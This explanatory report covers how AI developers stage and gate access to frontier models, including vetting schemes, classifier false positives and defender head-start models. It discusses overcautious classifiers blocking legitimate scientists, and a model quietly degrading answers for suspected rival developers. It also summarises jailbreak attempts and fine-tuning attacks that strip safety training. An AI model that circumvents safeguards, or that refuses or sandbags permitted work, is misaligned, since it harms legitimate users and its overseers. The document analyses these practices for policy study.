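# Staged, conditional access to frontier AI models for outside developers

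## What does it mean to give outsiders staged, conditional access to a frontier model?

Under staged, conditional access, the company that built an AI model opens it to outsiders in steps, usually a few organisations first and larger groups later, and sets conditions on who may use it and for what. The largest American developers now release many of their strongest models this way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. OpenAI responded to the same worry by offering strong cyber tools to more people and checking their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

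A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Because this definition is relative, a model drops out of the category once enough better ones arrive, even if it hasn't changed. A restriction that made sense when it was introduced may therefore protect very little a year later.

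### Weights and hosted access

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can give outsiders the weights, or keep the weights and let outsiders use the model remotely.

If the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) and pass copies on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and that users can fine-tune away its safeguards (the training and filters that stop it from helping with certain requests). Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

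With hosted access, the model stays on its maker's or a cloud provider's computers. The user sends a request and gets back an answer, usually through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. The host can watch how people use the model, cap their usage, cut someone off, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Toh and Jain point out that the host can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Hosting doesn't prevent all tampering, and they also cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning API, but the provider can at least notice and respond.

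A halfway option is to send the weights only to approved people, but its record is poor. Meta tried this with LLaMA in February 2023, judging researchers' requests case by case, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*). Stability AI had meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days in (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). A developer can enforce conditions only if it keeps some control over users after admitting them, so in practice conditional access to a frontier model means hosted access.

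### Who, what and when

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) analyse access as a combination of the part of a model someone can reach, what they may do with it, and the group they belong to. Combining the first two and adding time gives the model's developer three things to vary: what access to give, to whom, and when.

Developers can give access to a list of named organisations, to anyone who passes a check, or to any paying customer. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's trusted access programme for security work, which launched in February 2026. The programme soon had several tiers, and users who verified themselves more thoroughly could unlock more powerful capabilities, up to a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. The developer doesn't always choose alone. In June 2026, OpenAI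 at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

Outsiders can get different versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products in June that used the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards in the form of classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or requests that appear aimed at distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), and hand them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to security partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. A planned programme for biology researchers would lift the biology and chemistry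 safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Conditions can differ even among members of the public. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more for users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Most customers see only a model's answers, but some outsiders are given more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to show four outside assessors its source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

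Money and hardware also limit what people get. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that making a system available does not settle who can use it, because users also need resources and a usable interface. Anthropic priced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Some staging is a way to ration computing capacity. Anthropic phased Fable 5 into its subscription plans because it had limited capacity and could not predict demand.

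The interval between restricted and general access can be short. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after Mythos Preview and said it had spent the time making safeguards strong enough for the public, so the release date depended on the safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI reserved its most capable cybersecurity model for vetted security teams, then two weeks later began selling models with comparable capabilities to the public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*.

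### Kinds of outsider

The largest professional group is product builders, the companies and programmers who put a hosted model inside their own software or use it to write that software. Most wait for general release, when any customer can use the model, but a few are given access earlier. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic let selected customers test it. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that the model had made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Anthropic chose which testimonials to print, so they are weak evidence about the typical user. But they do show that early access gives Stripe a head start on learning what the model can do, and gives Anthropic test results and advertising.

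Rival developers train frontier models of their own. They can often buy hosted access like anyone else, but they may not get the same service. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes an intervention in Fable 5 that makes the model less useful, without telling the user, when it detects someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. A product builder can also become a rival. If a company that sells a coding assistant on top of another developer's model decides to train its own, its supplier has a reason to treat it differently. Builders and rivals have the most at stake commercially in admission, and they compete with each other and sometimes with the developer that decides whether to admit them.

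Security defenders want capabilities that public safeguards block, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. When a model is strong at hacking, defenders are usually the first group to get access. For example, Anthropic gave defenders and makers of critical software access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

The schemes for academics listed in *After the Award* (2026) include several that give out usage credits, as well as Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Credits lower the price of using a model, while verification can change what the model will do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the verification programme.

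Evaluators need access to a model to test whether it is dangerous, not to build with it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says they typically have limited access, technical information and time, and argues that wider access would make them less likely to miss a dangerous capability.

### Where the practice came from

The term "staged release" entered AI with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (essentially weights), because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce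 the work, but argued that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

At that point OpenAI had promised only to revisit the matter in six months. It introduced the label in May, when it released a 355-million-parameter version, and MIT Technology Review described the new policy as a revision of the earlier stance. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI gave the larger versions to research partners, including Cornell University, which studied how easily machine-written text deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute, which studied how extremists might use the model.

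OpenAI published the results in November. In Cornell's survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury team had shown that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

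The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. It could mean that staging worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and there was no equivalent model released all at once to compare it with. Another worry is that a developer that compares each version mainly with the previous one can approve a series of small steps that add up to a large one. GPT-2's credibility score rose by 0.84 from May to November, more than four times the final increase that reassured OpenAI.

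How much time OpenAI gained also depended on what other developers did. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that builds tools for sharing models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington voluntarily held back, adopting staged releases of their own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the episode as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. Staged release gave OpenAI no lasting control, because it published the weights at each stage and could not take them back.

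*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) contributed the idea of controlling how people use a model. It argues that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without having a copy. A developer can therefore allow some uses and not others, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Publishing only part of the information works badly for a technology with good and bad uses, because no amount of how-to knowledge lets someone achieve only the good ones. The paper gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the final piece of code that produced text because they were concerned about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot, while those who couldn't fill the gap were unable to use it at all.

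Under structured access, a developer lets outsiders use a model but withholds the information behind it. This requires both use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, either through the software or through procedures such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. Structured access matters for staging because a developer that has widened access can narrow it again, or withdraw a single capability that turned out badly.

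Solaiman then described six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open access makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes risks harder to control. Solaiman treats gating, the selection of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with almost any technical route. On this scale, language models had tended to become more closed since GPT-2, especially the more powerful ones from large companies.

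The gradient ended a crude argument about "open" versus "closed", but present arrangements fit only loosely on a single line. Staged release moves a model along that line; GPT-2 began as a staged model and ended up downloadable, as Solaiman acknowledges. Kembery and colleagues object that a spectrum suggests that what people can do with a model grows evenly with openness. Anthropic's tiers support their objection, since the version for security teams is neither more nor less open than the version for biologists, and each group can do things that the other can't.

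### What staging is for

Developers and their critics attribute four aims to staging. The first is to let the people who get early access repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. The second is to let the developer and everyone else learn how the model behaves in real use. The third is to limit misuse by keeping some capabilities from most people. The fourth is to give the developer, or the customers it favours, a commercial or strategic advantage. Developers mention this last aim less often, although Shevlane noted that commercial factors partly explained the arrangements for GPT-3.

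These aims conflict. Limiting access to a small vetted group reduces misuse, but the group will discover fewer unforeseen uses. Strict safeguards also affect legitimate users. Anthropic redirected most biology and chemistry questions from Fable 5 to its weaker model, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate scientists. Before launching Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Defenders who get a model early to patch their systems may also gain an advantage over competitors who had to wait.

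Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a restriction was adopted for safety or for profit. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, OpenAI and Anthropic have far stronger models that they have not released, and one idea under consideration is to offer these only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, never in full to the public. That would keep dangerous capabilities away from most attackers. It would also limit product builders to whatever the applications allowed, with no later stage that gave them fuller access.

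## How does a developer decide who gets in, and what must they accept?

A developer that gives some outsiders more access than the public gets must sort strangers mostly by the documents they submit, and then monitor what they do. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this with the "know your customer" checks at banks. A bank learns each customer's normal activity so that it can spot anything unusual, and it examines risky customers more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such access schemes for security work and for biology.

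### From application to suspension

Applicants start by proving who they are. Individuals applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program provide a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give a legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. To join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy.

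These checks can confirm that a real person or a registered company is behind an account, but not what they intend to do. They also fail. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillers who work through thousands of fake accounts. Errors hurt honest people too. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no promise of approval. Some facts are hard to establish at all. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

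A verified person can still lend out an account. A hardware key makes this harder, because the borrower needs the device. Companies are harder to police, since their programs often log in with API keys, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. Anthropic requires approved organisations to attest that they replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will refuse long-lived keys even in its entry tier. It also caps its two higher tiers at 75 and 25 users and admits only members of the team named in the application, but an approved employee can still run a request for somebody else.

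Next, the developer asks what the applicant wants the model for and looks for signs that they already do such work. Anthropic's middle tier covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An established testing firm needs only one form of proof, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent redacted report or client reference. This is reasonable evidence of experience, but it favours applicants with a public track record, which a skilled newcomer may lack. Individuals can't apply for this tier.

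OpenAI's biology schemes put more weight on the institution. The criteria in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Those in *Request access*, the form for the GPT-Rosalind life-science models, also include a named person accountable for safety. A dishonest employee of a respectable institute could meet both sets of criteria.

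The developer then assigns a tier. Anthropic's entry tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids or flight software, and Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that one in the meantime. A single tier can be a poor match for a company whose staff do different kinds of work. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user, whether or not they do security work.

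Under OpenAI's biology terms, an approved customer must warrant that its application is accurate, use the model only for the approved research, and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also have ways for staff to report misconduct, controls against rogue insiders, and someone to oversee access. If it breaches the terms, it must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund and change the terms by posting new ones. These terms give a university or a drug company strong reasons to comply, because it has money and a reputation to lose, but they do little to deter a fake company that has neither. Much of the contract also relies on promises that OpenAI can't easily check.

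For companies that build products, the hardest term to accept is usually the restriction to internal use. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from passing on their access through anything their own customers use, and directs them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic considers each outside service or product separately. It may allow one whose customers receive only finished results or can't direct the model themselves, but it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Without such restrictions, every customer of an approved firm could get access without being approved themselves. Under these rules, a security start-up can use the less restricted model on its own code but can't sell a chatbot built on it.

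Once a customer has a tier, the developer adjusts the safeguards to match. OpenAI leaves the change off by default, so an approved user must turn it on for a request. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, brings fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. Anthropic's security programme changes only the cyber safeguards and forbids uses such as extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Both companies warn that approved users will still find some legitimate work blocked.

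Developers also need records to monitor how their models are used. A request to list the machines on a network looks innocent on its own, but may not after fifty other requests. Anthropic requires members of its security programme to let it retain their data, unless they have an exemption. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, only from approved internet addresses. However, each developer sees only the traffic through its own systems, so if someone splits a task between two companies' models, each company sees only part of it.

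Finally, the developer can narrow or end access. Anthropic reserves this right "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, individuals can lose approval simply because their account no longer has a qualifying hardware key, and fixing the problem does not automatically restore approval. Suspension stops further use, but the customer keeps any exploit they have already obtained.

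### How the schemes compare

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Set beside the two security programmes, it looks like this:

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What approval adds | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Blue: verified adults and organisations. Red: organisations only | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer on newer ones too, plus specialised cyber models | Try again if the system offers it; Support can't override the decision or explain the checks |
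| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Defense: individuals and organisations. Higher tiers: organisations with evidence of security work | Eased cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing beneficial research under good oversight; US university labs have their own route | Discovery: everyday science, with stricter monitoring. Research: more capable models for frontier work | Follow the decision notice, or ask Support about the next step |

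Applicants can check themselves more easily against Anthropic's criteria, because Anthropic lists the documents that count. OpenAI weighs factors such as risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably helps large defenders and gives a small one little idea of its chances. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region, so it excludes some honest defenders before anyone looks at their work. All of these routes of appeal lead back to the company that refused the applicant, not to an outside body.

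### One model, two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the clearest example of safeguards that depend on the user, because they share the same underlying model. Fable's classifiers can respond to the model's output as well as the user's request. When they send a request to Claude Opus 4.8, the user gets a notice. Anthropic at first gave no such notice when it limited help with building frontier AI, but began to after criticism, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

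Anthropic said Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the more than 95% of sessions without a fallback. That figure is an average across all customers, though. Someone who writes accounting software might never see a fallback, while a working biologist would have seen one in nearly every session.

The classifiers flagged so much because Anthropic built in what it calls a safety margin. Because a classifier can't perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, Anthropic chose to block many that were probably fine, so that a harmful request would have to look very innocent to get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards, since a weak jailbreak may unlock only the harmless material in the margin. The margin was especially wide in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*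 (2026) explains that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Soon after launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this technique over 99% of the time, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The gain in safety was probably small. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and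 that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

The retention rule applies to both products. Anthropic keeps all business traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that reaches it through other companies' platforms. It says it does not train on the data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. It keeps the data to catch attacks spread over many requests and to find classifier mistakes. In some cases it keeps data for longer, and according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an Anthropic white paper sets out those cases.

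Anthropic then loosened the arrangement in steps. In August it retrained the biology classifier and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. This mainly helped people with medical or school-level questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology.

Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software but not to write exploits for them. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from the rule change, so it does not measure how much better the classifier had become at telling good requests from bad. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The access programme for biologists that Anthropic had planned in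 June admitted its first participants under the name Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations.

Anthropic also loosened its data requirements. Under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring will run on records that stay in the customer's cloud storage, and by default the customer will do any human review. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists 30-day retention as the default, but says eligible customers can use the model with no retention until the new system is ready. As a result, the records that the June rule was supposed to create do not yet exist for those customers.

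Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing it produced about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Combining the two cyber reductions would leave about a sixth of the blocks that users met before 5.1, though Anthropic measured them on different sets of products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Enterprise customers who have not gone through verification can now use Mythos 5.2, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. The product's design replaces the background check, since these customers can use the model only for scanning and can't give it arbitrary instructions.

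### Why a good filter still blocks honest people

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a filter catches 99% of these attempts but wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are misuse, and the filter blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 honest requests. That is about 101 honest requests blocked for each misuse attempt, so someone who assumes that a flagged request shows bad intent would be wrong about 99% of the time.

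In general, if misuse makes up a share $m$ of requests, and the filter catches a share $c$ of misuse and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest requests, then the number of honest requests blocked per misuse stopped is

$$\frac{f(1-m)}{cm}.$$

When $m$ is tiny, this number is large unless $f$ is tiny too. Catching the last 1% of misuse would hardly change it, but cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 would bring it down to about ten. Even then, if errors fell at random, someone who sends 200 requests a day would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. In practice, most errors fall on a few professions, such as security engineering, because their requests all resemble the ones the filter is meant to block.

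Whether 101 blocked honest requests are too many depends on how much harm each block does and what the filter prevents. The blocks are easy to defend when the filter prevents help with a biological weapon, especially if the honest user gets an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. They are much harder to defend when it prevents help with an exploit that weaker models can write anyway, as in the Amazon case. The harm from a block also varies. On one test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened, because an interruption in the middle of a long job can ruin all of it. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. A developer under such pressure may loosen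 its filters for commercial reasons, which would reduce the number of blocks just as a better classifier would. An outsider would need to know how much misuse gets through to tell the two apart.

Official false-positive figures understate how often honest users are affected, because Anthropic counts only the blocks it did not intend. When the rule on research biology sends a vaccine researcher's question to an older model, the researcher gets a worse answer, but Anthropic does not count this as a false positive. A better classifier will not help that researcher. Anthropic would have to change the rule or grant an exemption.

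The same arithmetic is the best argument for vetting. If checks reduce misuse among approved users to one request in a million, the filter in the example would block about 10,000 honest requests for each attempt it stopped. Relaxing the filter for that group makes sense if the vetting works. But approved users are more skilled than the public and face weaker safeguards, so each malicious user who passes the checks can do more damage.

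### Making the decision legible

Before any of these programmes existed, Kembery and Reed (2024) argued in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that companies decided who got access in an ad hoc and opaque way. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a Responsible Access Policy, with an Access Assessment Matrix to make its decisions clear. The matrix pairs each style of access, such as chatting with a model or fine-tuning it, with each group of users, such as governments, research organisations and the public. The company would test what the model can do under each style of access, judge each group's skill, resources and likely aims, and then decide whether to allow each combination.

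The same idea works for permissions. Applied to Anthropic's published rules as of November 2026, a simplified grid would look like this:

| | Find flaws in source code | Confirm that a flaw is exploitable | Develop attack tools | Research biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any customer | Yes | Often blocked | No | Mostly no |
| Defense Access | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Red Team Access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
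| Life sciences programme | Yes | Often blocked | No | Yes |

Customers can use the grid to see what access they can get, and critics can ask why a particular cell denies it. The grid doesn't include the reasons. Kembery and Reed wanted companies to support each cell with evidence and to commit in advance to when they would extend access ("roll-forward") or withdraw it ("roll-back"). Where the evidence was unclear, they suggested a trial period on a closely monitored API. They urged particular caution about access that a company can't take back.

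Since 2024, the companies have moved some way towards this proposal on who may apply, and Anthropic's list of accepted evidence is fairly precise. They have moved much less on withdrawal, where both keep wide discretion. They can reasonably argue that a public rule about exactly what triggers suspension would let an attacker work out how far they could go, and that a full account of the identity checks would help a forger. That argument is weaker against publishing totals. A company could report how many applicants it refused in each cell, how many got in on a second attempt and how many it later suspended, without helping a forger. Outsiders could use those numbers to make a first estimate of how many honest people the vetting turns away.

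## How long should the first group have a model before everyone else?

Defenders who get a model before attackers do can use the time to repair flaws, but only if they have it to themselves for long enough. How long this exclusive window should last depends on how fast defenders make repairs, how much damage attackers could do afterwards, and what everyone else loses by waiting.

### Why defenders need a head start

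An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it. A defender who finds the same flaw has to write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker will therefore finish first unless the defender has some other advantage.

The software industry's usual answer is coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker in private and typically allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. This protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, and they may well find it once they have the same AI model as defenders. The danger continues after the patch ships, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Turning a patch into an exploit this way used to take days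 or weeks, and now takes hours.

Landolt and colleagues study the order in which attackers and defenders should get a model. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The AI developer chooses a release policy, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit each flaw. In every round, each side attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on the AI model it has. Once the attacker has a working exploit, the damage it does each round depends on the share of machines that have not yet installed a patch. Releasing the model to both sides speeds up both, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, as it does when neither side gets the model. The defender does best when it gets the model first, and so does the developer, even after counting the cost of delay. The success rates came from a panel of language models standing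 in for experts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, and the case for giving defenders the model first rests more on the structure of the race.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has a formula that makes the same point. Let $m$ be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and $\mu$ the rate at which it repairs them. Let $r$ be the productivity of the attacker's search, $c_A$ the cost of that search, and $v$ the value of a successful attack. The chance that the attacker succeeds is then

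$$p = 1-\sqrt{\frac{m\,\mu\,c_A}{v\,r}},$$

and once the fraction reaches one, the attacker gives up. Suppose the chance starts at 50%. A model that doubles both $m$ and $r$ leaves it at 50%. If only the defender gets the model, the chance falls to 29%. Doubling the speed of repair would help just as much, so a window and a faster patching process are partly substitutes. Attackers in this game may at first search harder as defenders get better at finding flaws, but their chance of success still falls.

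### Liability and the hurried attacker

Early access does little good if defenders don't use it to fix flaws. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how to combine early access with liability, the duty to pay for harm. For example, a bank and an attacker may both search the bank's software for unknown flaws, and the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. Early access lets the bank find and repair flaws before any attack begins, but the bank has less reason to spend money on repairs if it can leave most of the loss to its customers.

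Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, because the attacker responds to what the bank is likely to do. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly, it hurries to find one while some are left. In an example with invented numbers, raising the bank's share of the harm from 70% to 100% leads it to spend another $3 million on defence. This would cut expected harm by $4 million if the attacker kept its old pace, but the attacker speeds up, so the cut is only $2 million, which is $1 million less than the extra spending.

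An attacker who does not yet have the model can't respond by using it faster, so a longer window makes stronger liability more attractive. In the main case that Gans analyses, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But every extra week also delays access for everyone else who would benefit from the model. That delay can favour a shorter window with partial liability, and the case for both grows with the value of wide access. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, depending on how these effects balance.

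Gans also considers AI progress that makes both sides better at searching. Staging is then the best choice in more situations, but the best window does not necessarily get longer, presumably because the bank also finishes its repairs sooner. These policy results hold when the bank starts with little exposure, and a company with decades of old code may start with far more.

### What a few more weeks buy

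A simple illustration, separate from Gans's model, shows why the length of the window matters so much. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and defenders find and fix each one with probability 0.2 per week. The chance that they have fixed all ten after $t$ weeks is

$$\left(1-0.8^{t}\right)^{10}.$$

The chance of a complete repair is about 0.5% after 4 weeks, 49% after 12 and 89% after 20. The average number of flaws left falls much faster, from ten to about four after 4 weeks and to 0.7 after 12. So at 12 weeks, defenders have fixed 93% of the flaws on average but have only about an even chance of having fixed them all. Later weeks also add less, with the thirteenth raising the chance of a complete repair by about eight percentage points and the twenty-first by about two.

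Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, so defenders will fix the easy ones first, and the rest will probably be harder for attackers to find too. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time it takes to install fixes. If a tenth of all machines install the patch each week, full protection takes another ten weeks.

Adding losses to the same illustration shows when each policy is best. Suppose a breach causes a loss of 100 and is certain if any flaw remains when attackers get the model. Each week without general access causes a fixed loss, and the model is obsolete after a year, so withholding it for its whole useful life causes 52 times that weekly loss.

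| Chance of fixing each flaw per week | Cost of a week's delay | Cost of immediate release | Cost with the best window | Cost of withholding | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 29 (24 weeks) | 52 | Staging |
| 0.2 | 4 | 100 | 88 (17 weeks) | 208 | Staging |
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 | Any window costs over 100 | 520 | Immediate release |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 53 (43 weeks) | 52 | Withholding |

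As wide access becomes more valuable, the best window shrinks, until it is best to release the model to everyone immediately. Withholding the model is narrowly the best option when repair is so slow that the window would take up most of the model's useful life. The table leaves out liability and the attacker's urgency, but even without them the answer depends heavily on the repair rate. Before 2026, nobody had much evidence on how fast defenders with a frontier model would repair their software.

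### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes who got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which participants could use to defend their own software and open-source software. The twelve launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

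Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the April launch. Some partners had a longer head start because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April, while the organisations that joined on 2 June had only a week. In the ten-flaw illustration, nine weeks would give a 24% chance of repairing all ten flaws.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

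Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, fixed far less. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to them and they had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The share patched had doubled to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Outside security firms had also reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws. Human checking was the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to write patches.

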